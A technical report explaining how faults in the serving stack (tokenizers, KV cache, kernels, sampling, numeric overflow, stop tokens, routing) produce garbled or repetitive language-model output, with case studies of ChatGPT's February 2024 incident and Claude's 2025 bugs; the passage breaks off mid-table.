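# Serving bugs as hidden causes of garbled and looping output from language models

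## How model weights become text, and where serving can go wrong

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user: the routing of requests, the program that runs the model, the compiler and chips underneath, the interface, and any agent software around the model. A serving bug is a fault in this stack that changes the model's output without changing its weights. Some serving bugs make answers only slightly worse, while others produce degenerate output, meaning garbled characters, incoherent words, or a loop that repeats a token, phrase or passage.

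When a deployed model prints nonsense or repeats itself, the fault may lie in the weights or in something between the weights and the screen, and the user sees the same broken text either way. In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers, and the cause was three separate serving bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Telling a serving fault from a model fault starts with knowing how the serving stack handles a request.

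### From the message to a row of tokens

If the model works as an agent, the request starts in the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It gathers instructions, a list of tools and a note on the working directory, then adds the user's message at the end. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result and sends the whole history back to the model, so the history grows with every round. Once the history passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

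A harness that loses or duplicates part of the history gives a correctly working model a false record of what has happened. The symptom is an agent that redoes finished work or contradicts itself. Some harness bugs don't affect the text. An early version of Codex listed certain tools in an inconsistent order, and the only effect Bolin reports is that the servers could not reuse stored computation.

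The model takes one continuous sequence as input, so a program has to join the list of messages together, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This layout is called the chat template, and for Codex, OpenAI's server applies it. If the template is wrong, the input has a format the model wasn't trained on, and the model may write the user's next message as well as its own, or leave stray markers in the visible answer.

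Next, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an integer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from five inference engines, the programs that run the weights on the hardware and produce tokens. In one of these bugs, llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, split strings such as "china" in the wrong places. The model then receives different integers from the ones it learned for that word, so its answer is likely to be based on a misreading of the question.

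A large service runs many copies of the same model and must choose one for each request. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, each copy's score is four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones, and the new request goes to the copy with the lowest score (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). The copies may differ in hardware or settings. If one is faulty or unsuited to the request, the symptom comes and goes, and a user who resends the same prompt may get a good answer.

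### Prefill, decode and the stored context

The engine handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it passes all the prompt's tokens through the model together and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it makes one more pass for each additional token. Every pass computes intermediate results that later tokens will need, and the engine stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default and returns the blocks to a shared pool when a request ends. Some services run prefill and decode on separate machines and copy the cache from one to the other.

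During decode, the model can access the conversation only through the cache, so damage to the cache changes what the model reads. Liu and colleagues list a llama.cpp bug that shifted cache entries incorrectly. Timing errors can also cause harm if a decode step reads a block before its contents have arrived, or after another request has taken the block over. The model then continues from a context that doesn't match the conversation. The answer would probably start well and then drift or become garbled, and this would probably happen more often when the servers are busy.

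Engines also save time by batching, which means sending many users' requests through the model in one pass. Masks keep each request from reading the others, but the batch size can still affect the results through rounding. Precision is the number of bits the hardware uses for each number, and many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant decimal digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the rounding with three-digit decimals, where 1230 plus 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because each addition rounds, the order of the additions affects the total. Kernels, the small programs that each perform one mathematical operation on the chip, add numbers in an order that depends partly on batch size. The compiler, which translates the model's operations into kernels for a particular chip, can also change the order or move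 numbers from one precision to another.

Rounding of this kind is normal and shifts results slightly, but mismatched precision settings can produce wrong tokens. Liu and colleagues record this happening when someone converted a model at 8-bit precision and ran it in an engine set to bf16. A compiler error can also put an implausible word in an otherwise ordinary sentence, and it may appear only on one type of chip or at certain batch sizes.

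### From scores to a word

Each pass ends in the logits, the raw scores that the model gives every possible next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator or user chooses, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between candidates and a high one narrows them. At temperature 0 engines skip the lottery and take the top token every time, which is greedy decoding.

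Two further settings cut off the unlikely end of the list. Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler then rescales what is left so that it sums to one, and draws a token at random. For a vocabulary of four tokens and the prompt "The capital of France is", with invented logits, the numbers come out like this:

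| Candidate | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 4 | 98.0% | 84.2% | 60.9% | 88.1% |
| the | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| located | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 13.6% | 0 |
| Париж (Russian for Paris) | −2 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0 |

If a Russian word has a 0.2% chance of appearing at each step, a 500-token answer has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. The sampler's cut-off prevents this by excluding unlikely tokens. A sampler that fails to apply it will insert foreign or senseless words into otherwise good prose, even when every logit is correct.

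The reverse error, losing a good candidate, does more damage. If a fault removes "Paris" before the draw at T = 1, rescaling divides its probability among the others: "the" rises to 72%, "located" to 27% and the Russian word to 1.3%, six times its correct probability. Engines also remove candidates on purpose. Gordic explains that when an answer must follow a fixed format, vLLM sets the logit of every token the format forbids to minus infinity, and updates the list of permitted tokens after each draw. If that list no longer matches the text, it can exclude every sensible word. In the example, a list that permits only "Париж" gives it a probability of 100%, however low its original probability was.

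Samplers can also carry state from one token to the next. Liu and colleagues note that one sampling method in llama.cpp kept a running variable that separate workers shared by mistake, so concurrent requests could interfere with each other's sampling.

### Stopping, and the way back to text

A model marks the end of its answer by generating a special stop token. The engine has to recognise this token and end the request, because the model can't end it. If the engine misses the token, it keeps running the model, which generates more text after the answer is finished. Engines also stop at a length limit or at a phrase the operator has specified.

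Many users of Meta's Llama 3 saw it keep generating text after it had finished its answer. In *Not stopping after first generation*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Techinix describes giving the model five worked examples and a request. The model produced an answer in the desired format, followed by the marker that ends a turn, but generation continued. Another assistant turn opened with an apology for a mistake, and the output went on to include thanks for the correction, a request for the next text, and "Still waiting...". Seven turns later the model produced "Bye for now!" and then opened another turn.

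The fault was in the model's list of stop token IDs. The documentation of Forgather, a software project for working with language models, lists three stop tokens for the Llama 3 chat models, one each for the end of a text, a message and a turn. It adds that the standard generation function reads only one setting, in a file that comes with the model, and ignores the stop token named in the tokenizer's own file. Another user in the thread found that passing the right stop tokens manually fixed the problem, and Meta then corrected the model's files. The maintainers of derived models had to make the same correction. In *Update generation_config.json*, alugowski copied Meta's second stop token into one of these models to fix inference that "does not stop".

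The last step turns tokens back into characters. One character, particularly outside the Latin alphabet, can span several tokens, and software that converts them one at a time will print replacement characters or garbled text. According to Liu and colleagues, llama.cpp once displayed certain Unicode characters correctly in the command line but wrongly in its server mode. The tokens were correct, so the fault was in how the server mode displayed them.

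### How one wrong token spreads

In text generation, each token the sampler picks becomes input for all the tokens after it, so a fault that lasts a millisecond can alter the next thousand words, whereas most software faults damage only one result.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, studied this by deliberately flipping bits during the computation of three open-weight models on thirteen tasks, with one fault per trial. They used greedy decoding so that any change in the answer had to come from the flip. Faults during prefill and at the first output token did the most harm, which fits the mechanism, since all later output depends on those steps. They propose generating the first token twice and comparing the two copies as a low-overhead safeguard.

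Some faults have no visible effect on the output. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions of a GPU running small models. Abnormal runs became more common as the number of faults per run rose from one to eight. That measure overstates the visible damage, because it counts a run as abnormal if it crashed or if a single token differed. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes a more severe case, in which a flip can turn a number into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), which spreads from layer to layer and can make the text incoherent.

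Small numerical differences can change the output of even a healthy model. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Over the full 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers. The only cause was rounding that varied with the batch. Once kernels added numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. Such differences can grow much larger in a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports variations of up to 9,000 tokens in length and 9% in accuracy for one small model in bf16.

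In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for points in a response where the choice of token changes the answer. They took a response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, swapped in other likely tokens one position at a time, and sampled many continuations from each. For one quiz question, the correct actress was the most common answer among the continuations until the 34th token, where a wrong answer suddenly became the most common. Some of these changes occurred at punctuation marks.

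All of these altered answers were still fluent, however. A single odd token usually leads a model to a different but readable answer. For the output to break down, either the fault must recur or the damaged text must make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the second effect with a simple task, keeping a running sum over many turns. They replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason before answering were unaffected, so current reasoning models may recover from a stray token that would have derailed older models.

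Loops reinforce themselves in the same way. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence has appeared, the more likely the model is to repeat it, and that the effect is strongest for sentences that were probable to begin with. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that the likelihood of repetition rose significantly after ten repeats in every model tested, and that even one repeated token can start the process. A brief serving fault that causes a few repetitions may therefore be enough to start a loop, which the model can continue after the fault has gone.

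### What starts a breakdown, and what supplies its wording

The trigger of a breakdown and the wording of the output that follows can have different sources. In the Llama 3 case, the trigger was a missing entry in a settings file, but the apologies and farewells came from the weights. After an assistant turn with no reply from the user, a remark about waiting is a reasonable guess at what comes next. A reader who went by the words alone would have diagnosed a confused or lonely machine and looked for the fault in training.

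Loops are similarly misleading about their cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a habit that models can learn in training and fall back on when uncertain about the next token. A corrupted cache can create that uncertainty, but so can a hard question on a server that is working correctly. Google's Gemini printed loops of self-reproach in 2025, and their wording doesn't identify the trigger either. Broken characters are slightly more informative because they can arise after the model has generated its tokens, though a model can also produce odd characters itself.

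### Weights, inference layer and harness

Possible triggers fall into three layers. The first is the weights, where training may have left a tendency that would show on any correct installation. The second is the inference layer, which runs from when a request reaches the provider to when text leaves it. It includes routing, the chat template, tokenizer, engine, compiler, chips, sampler, stop settings and the conversion back to text. The third is the harness, including the interface where the user reads the answer. The inference layer and the harness make up the serving stack.

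The layer a fault belongs to does not depend on who made the mistake. Meta published the faulty stop setting alongside the Llama 3 weights, but the setting was an instruction to the engine, and correcting it did not change the weights. It therefore counts as an inference fault. A breakdown can also have more than one cause. A model whose weights make it strongly prone to repetition may work well for months until a sampler fault produces something for it to repeat.

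Changing one layer while keeping the others the same narrows the search for a fault. A developer who posted *Gemma-3-1b-it having trouble with long promts, unlike VLLM* had been running a small Google model in vLLM without trouble. After a switch to another engine, MAX, the same model responded to a very long prompt with "The. The. The." Since the model had worked in vLLM, this suggests a fault in the inference layer, although the output alone could look like a weak model failing on a long text. The post does not establish which part of the inference layer failed.

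## ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024: wrong arithmetic and ordinary rounding

On the afternoon of Tuesday 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users began posting screenshots of nonsensical answers. VentureBeat (2024) described outputs that mixed Spanish and English unintelligibly, contained made-up words, or repeated phrases over and over. One rambling answer, which 404 Media reprinted from Reddit, included the phrase "the pool to the land to the top of the seam".

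Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* quotes a Reddit user who noticed that responses would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense", and another who asked, "Is my GPT having a stroke?" Some people saw a single phrase repeat until it filled the screen, and another got a long, manic essay in reply to a simple question. A user of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, reported the same trouble.

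OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) is the company's record of the incident. OpenAI announced at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time that it was investigating, and seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. Such a quick diagnosis suggests engineers already had a recent change to suspect. Sources disagree on when the incident ended. The status page lists ChatGPT as back to normal at 07:14 on 21 February, apparently in UTC, which would be 2:14 a.m. Eastern. Gizmodo gave the time as 11:14 a.m. Eastern and mentioned complaints in the early morning. The incident therefore lasted at least seven and a half hours, and perhaps more than sixteen.

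### What OpenAI explained

On the evening of 21 February, OpenAI explained that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model chose "slightly wrong numbers", so its words made no sense together. OpenAI traced the problem to inference kernels that "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations".

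By this account, the fault was in the inference layer, not the model's weights. OpenAI did not name the kernels, the operation they performed or the change that broke them, and it did not give the number of requests that went to affected machines. It also did not define "GPU configuration", which could mean a type of chip, the number of chips that share one copy of the model, or a setting.

The phrase "slightly wrong numbers" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to token numbers or to probabilities. Token numbers are only labels, so a number that is off by one stands for an unrelated word. Gizmodo understood OpenAI to mean that the model had chosen wrong probabilities, which would put the error in the logits or in the step that converts them. The answer in 404 Media fits Gizmodo's reading better because its small words mostly fall where English grammar allows them. A fault that swapped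 tokens for their neighbours in the list would probably not leave them in such grammatical positions.

At least two mechanisms could explain why answers started well and then decayed. Each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one, so even a steady rate of error produces text that gets worse. Engines may also use different kernels for prefill and decode. If only the decode kernels were faulty, the first token would be correct and errors would begin after it. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with both.

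### How a wrong sum becomes a wrong word

The last large computation before the sampler is a matrix multiplication. By then the model has condensed the conversation into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. For each candidate token, the kernel multiplies this list, entry by entry, with the token's row of weights and adds up the products to get the token's logit. All the earlier layers compute similar sums. A GPU has many cores, so the kernel may give each core part of a sum and then combine the partial results. If the kernel runs on a type or number of chips that its programmer did not plan for, it may lose a partial result, count one twice or read from the wrong place in memory.

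The effect on the text depends on how large the error is compared with the gaps between the candidates' logits. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a logit of 4 and "the" had 2, so an error of 0.01 would almost never matter. But if the kernel dropped enough of the sum to bring "Paris" down to 1, its probability at temperature 1 would fall from 84% to 21%, and "the" would become the most likely token at 57%. "The capital of France is the" is still grammatical, but the model has to continue from there, with new errors at the next token. Errors also tend to make strange words more likely, because a vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens or more and almost all of them are wrong at any given point. If each logit gets a random error, the logit of some senseless token is likely to rise a lot.

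A user's analysis on Nvidia's developer forum, *[SM121] 4 bugs causing ! output + gpt-oss-120B at 59 tok/s*, shows in more detail how a kernel can fail on one type of GPU. The user's machine was a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose chip has the version number 121. The engine vLLM has a fast kernel for models with 4-bit weights, and it allowed any chip with a high enough version number to run this kernel. The DGX Spark's chip passed the check, although the kernel does not work on it. The kernel returned rows in which every entry had the same wrong value, such as −28.625, and the models printed nothing but exclamation marks. The post lists four separate faults, and the output was still garbage after three of them were fixed.

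With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the same kernel produced repetition loops instead. The setting that should have switched the kernel off had a different name in that version of vLLM, which ignored the old name without warning. One bad kernel can therefore cause two different symptoms, depending on the model. ChatGPT's users also saw both nonsense and repetition.

### When every score is "not a number"

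A row of exclamation marks is also the typical result of overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for its format. The largest value in fp16, a 16-bit format, is 65,504, and a result beyond that becomes infinity. Some operations on infinity, such as dividing infinity by infinity, have no answer, so the hardware returns "not a number", or NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

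NaN spreads quickly through a model because of attention, the step in which each token uses information from the tokens before it. A softmax sets the weight of each earlier token, and its denominator is a sum over all of them. *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (2026) explains that one NaN in that sum makes every weight NaN. A single damaged token can therefore turn the values for all later tokens into NaN within one layer, and the final logits are all NaN.

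The sampler still has to return something. To find the highest logit, a simple program takes the first entry as the best so far and replaces it whenever it meets a greater one. Every comparison with NaN comes out false, so the first entry stays, and the program returns token number zero. (The numerical libraries NumPy and PyTorch treat NaN as the largest value and return the first one they find, which is again number zero.)

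In many vocabularies, token number zero is the exclamation mark. The vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, lists the printable characters first, starting with "!", and Qwen's models, among others, use the same order. The engine adds the exclamation mark to the input and runs the model again. The NaN values are still in the KV cache, so the next token is also an exclamation mark, and this repeats until the request reaches its length limit. The model's learned tendency to repeat plays no part in this loop, because the weights no longer influence which token comes out.

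A proposed correction to vLLM from April 2026 documents a complete case, with numbers. As wenqiangire-commits, in *[Bugfix][Gemma4] Fix vision fp16 overflow causing &lt;pad&gt; output*, explains, two of Google's Gemma 4 models subtract stored constants from the values that their image-processing part produces. The steps are these:

1. The constants reach about 54,000. If the value is below roughly −11,500, the subtraction goes past −65,504, and fp16 turns the result into minus infinity.
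2. The next step rescales the values by dividing them by their overall size. That size is now infinite, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN.
3. The NaN passes into the language part of the model, and the engine returns the padding token, a filler that users should never see. It is number zero in Gemma's vocabulary.

In the test, the model had to describe a picture in at most 50 tokens, and it returned the padding token 50 times. The log contained no warning. The temperature was 0.1, so this kind of loop can occur without greedy decoding. The proposed fix runs the image part in bf16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range and fewer for digits. With that change, the model described the picture normally.

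Engine developers have run into this problem in other models. In llama.cpp, one line of code lists the model families whose attention scores need 32-bit arithmetic, with the comment "otherwise we get NaNs". Gerganov (2024) added Qwen2 to the list in *llama : use F32 precision in Qwen2 attention and no FA (#8412)*.

Some software reports an error when this happens instead of printing a character. One user of a model on Hugging Face, for example, got a message about infinite or NaN probabilities. An error is less pleasant for the user but much easier to diagnose.

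### Other routes to the same exclamation marks

Engineers cannot identify the arithmetic fault from the symptom alone. Several of the documented cases involve quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Qwen's *GPTQ*, a documentation page about one quantization method, lists as a known issue that a 4-bit version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model prints only exclamation marks when vLLM spreads it over several GPUs. Qwen suggests running it on one GPU, among other remedies. Qwen does not state the cause, but this is another fault that appears only in certain GPU configurations. The 4-bit version of a larger, 72-billion-parameter model instead fails to stop and then repeats a character, a phrase or whole paragraphs.

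In a case that a developer traced to its source, the error was a matter of adding one. A quantized weight is a small integer q, and the engine recovers the original weight as

w = (q − zero) × scale

where "zero" is the integer that stands for a weight of 0. An older file format stores this integer minus one, so the engine has to add one back. According to *Enhancing GPTQv2 Format Support in vLLM*, a newer format stores the exact integer, and vLLM added one anyway. The mistake matters most at very low precision. With 2-bit weights, q can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If zero is 1 and the scale is 0.1, the weights should be −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but vLLM would have computed −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Every weight in the group is too low by a full step. The engine loaded such models without an error, and they printed repeated exclamation marks. The file held the right weights throughout, so this was still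 a serving bug.

*FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* describes another case, in which vLLM ran Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images, with a KV cache stored in 8 bits. The largest value in this 8-bit format is 448, so vLLM divides each number by a scale before storing it. With one optional setting, vLLM computed the scale from the first request and never updated it. In the post's example, the first request sets a limit of 11.2, and when a later image produces values between 12 and 20, the cache returns 11.2 for all of them.

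This part of the explanation follows directly from the code that the post quotes. The next part, from identical values to NaN, is more doubtful because it relies on a normalisation step that subtracts the mean, and Qwen's language models use one that does not. If the engine reuses stored results for prompts that begin the same way, the damaged entries can also affect a later user's request.

ChatGPT's output in February 2024 contained varied words in two languages, emojis and recognisable grammar. An engine can't produce any of these from logits that are all NaN, so the kernels must have returned ordinary numbers that were still somewhat related to the conversation but wrong enough to change the words.

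### Why the order of addition matters

Correct kernels also return slightly inexact numbers, because each addition rounds, and this is not a bug. Thinking Machines, the AI company whose experiment with 1,000 identical prompts appeared earlier, gives an extreme example of how the order of addition affects the total:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, which is too few to record 1e20 plus 0.1, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines also added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all tiny.

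The sums inside a model are less extreme, but the number formats are coarser. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which this report cited earlier under its other title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078 and anything less than halfway there rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back to 1. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

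### How other people's requests change an answer

The order in which a kernel adds numbers can vary because the fastest order depends on how much work there is. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and the engine is processing 500 requests together. The kernel can give each core whole rows of numbers to add from start to finish. With only a few requests, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel cuts each row into pieces, has several cores add one piece each, and combines the partial sums. The numbers are the same, but adding them in a different order can change the last digit of the total.

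The number of requests in the batch depends on how busy the service is, so someone who sends the same prompt twice at temperature zero can get two different answers. Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. That difference is small relative to the numbers being added, since each result was a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million.

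Many engineers had a different explanation. They thought output varied because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues also mention the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes this account and disputes it. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. According to the company, the usual kernels for running a language model avoid additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. The same batch gives the same output every time, so the output varies because the batch does. This better explains what happens on a busy server, and it doesn't undermine the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose.

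The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines had to rewrite normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the only operations in the model that add up long rows. Attention was the hardest, because decoding with a long KV cache is slow unless several cores share the work. Standard kernels split the cache into a number of pieces that varies with the load, so they might cut 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and into a different number under another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

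These kernels made the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman match. With ordinary kernels, even the most common answer had appeared only 78 times. But the batch-invariant kernels are slower. For 1,000 short requests to a small Qwen model on one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. A provider would need a good reason to accept such a slowdown for all its traffic.

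### How far rounding changes the answers

Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect test results. They ran five benchmarks with greedy decoding on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. They ran each test in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the spread (standard deviation) across the 12 settings for problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

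| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Length in tokens, bf16 | Length in tokens, fp32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

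AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Scores on the other benchmarks vary less. The number format still makes a striking difference, and in fp32 the variation disappears on AIME and is small on the other benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits.

The reasoning models vary more because their answers are much longer, which gives rounding more chances to change a token, and because their two most likely next tokens are often almost equally probable. In one example, "know" had a probability of 50% and "have" 44% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

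In a September 2026 follow-up, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues examined these near-ties by comparing bf16 with fp16 on the same hardware, since a service may run one copy of a model in each format. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. In 30 of those, the two best candidates were exactly tied in bf16 at the point where the answers split. Where the answers agreed, the typical gap between the top two logits was about 5.9. Rounding errors occurred in both groups but changed the token only where the gap was tiny.

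Du and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the logits in fp32 whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at around 1% of steps. On one type of GPU, the share of identical answers rose by 22 to 36 percentage points, and responses took less than 4% longer. Using fp32 in more of the model reduced agreement, as their analysis had predicted. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, so the method would help a busy service little.

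Most, but not all, of these changes are harmless. On a set of programming problems, a small Qwen model wrote identical code in the two formats only 26% of the time, but the test results matched in 98% of cases. On mathematics problems, the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. An investigator who replays a prompt is therefore likely to see different wording, and sometimes a different answer, even if the server has no fault. A mismatch between formats can cause a bug if other code depends on the numbers agreeing, as happened with bf16 and fp32 on Anthropic's TPUs in 2025.

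None of these three studies shows that rounding alone sends a healthy model into a loop, though the answer lengths reported by Yuan and colleagues leave the possibility open. They cut reasoning models off at 32,768 tokens, and answers to the same question varied in length by more than 9,000 tokens. A model could reach the limit by looping or by working at length on a hard problem, and the length of an answer doesn't show which happened. If one of two nearly tied tokens leads into a loop, rounding could decide which users see it, but the tendency to loop would still come from the weights.

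Rounding is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024. It can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable, but the replacement is then about as plausible as the original. To produce "the pool to the land to the top of the seam", the sampler has to pick one very unlikely word after another, which takes errors far larger than a rounded last digit.

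## Claude, August to September 2025: three overlapping serving bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) traces users' complaints about its Claude models that summer to three separate bugs. It gives far more detail than OpenAI's explanation had. A routing bug sent requests to the wrong servers. A corruption bug put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. A bug in an operation called approximate top-k could make the sampler drop the word that the model rated most likely.

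Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, but each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so engineers have to check every change on all of them.

| Bug | Models | Dates | Where | Effect on the text |
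| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to go out | Anthropic's own service; very small shares on Bedrock and Vertex AI | Lower quality |
| Corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus); 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs | Foreign characters, syntax errors in code |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) and 12 September (Opus) | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs | Worse choice of words |

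Some of the dates are uncertain by a day. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August for the change that set off the top-k bug. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, dates the end of that bug to 5 September instead of 4 September. It also states that the bug affected Opus 3, whereas Anthropic wrote in the postmortem only that it believed so.

### Short requests on long-context servers

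A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token window and had configured a group of servers for it. On 5 August, some short requests began going to these servers by mistake, at first about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spreads its load, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

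This bug affected a much smaller share of requests on the cloud platforms. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted could be much smaller, because an agent sends many requests in one session. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

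The errors were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, the follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Services often route this way because that server may still hold the conversation's KV cache. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 800 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong server. With independent routing, about 550 users are affected, most of them once or twice. If every user instead stays on the server that took the first request, eight users have all their requests misrouted and the other 992 have none. Anthropic's users were somewhere between these extremes, and the company did not publish how many bad answers the affected 30% received. Stickiness would explain why some people insisted that Claude had become unusable while others saw nothing wrong.

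Anthropic did not explain why a server configured for long inputs gives worse answers to short ones. cyanf (2025), in a discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues*, guessed that these servers compress the KV cache or let each token attend to only part of the earlier text. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that they ran a differently trained version of the model. Another possibility is a known weakness of some open-source engines, which stretch a model's context window by rescaling the positions of all tokens by a fixed factor, even when the input is short. This can make answers to short inputs worse.

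If Kellogg is right, the misrouted users got different weights from the ones they had requested. The fault would still lie in the serving stack, since both sets of weights were working as trained. Either way, the answers were readable. Anthropic described them only as degraded, and a user who saw one would have had no particular reason to suspect the routing.

### Thai greetings in English answers

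The corruption bug, which was easier to see, began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. An optimisation meant to speed up the model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. Some people who asked a question in English may have found "สวัสดี", Thai for "hello", in the middle of the answer. Others got Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

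Kellogg summarised this bug as the sampler choosing low-probability tokens. Anthropic's wording is different, and the difference matters for anyone trying to prevent such a fault. In the earlier example of "The capital of France is", a top-p setting of 0.95 removed the Russian word for Paris. Suppose a fault raises that word's logit from −2 to 3:

| Candidate | Correct logit | Correct probability | Logit with the fault | Probability with the fault |
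| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 4 | 84.2% | 4 | 64.4% |
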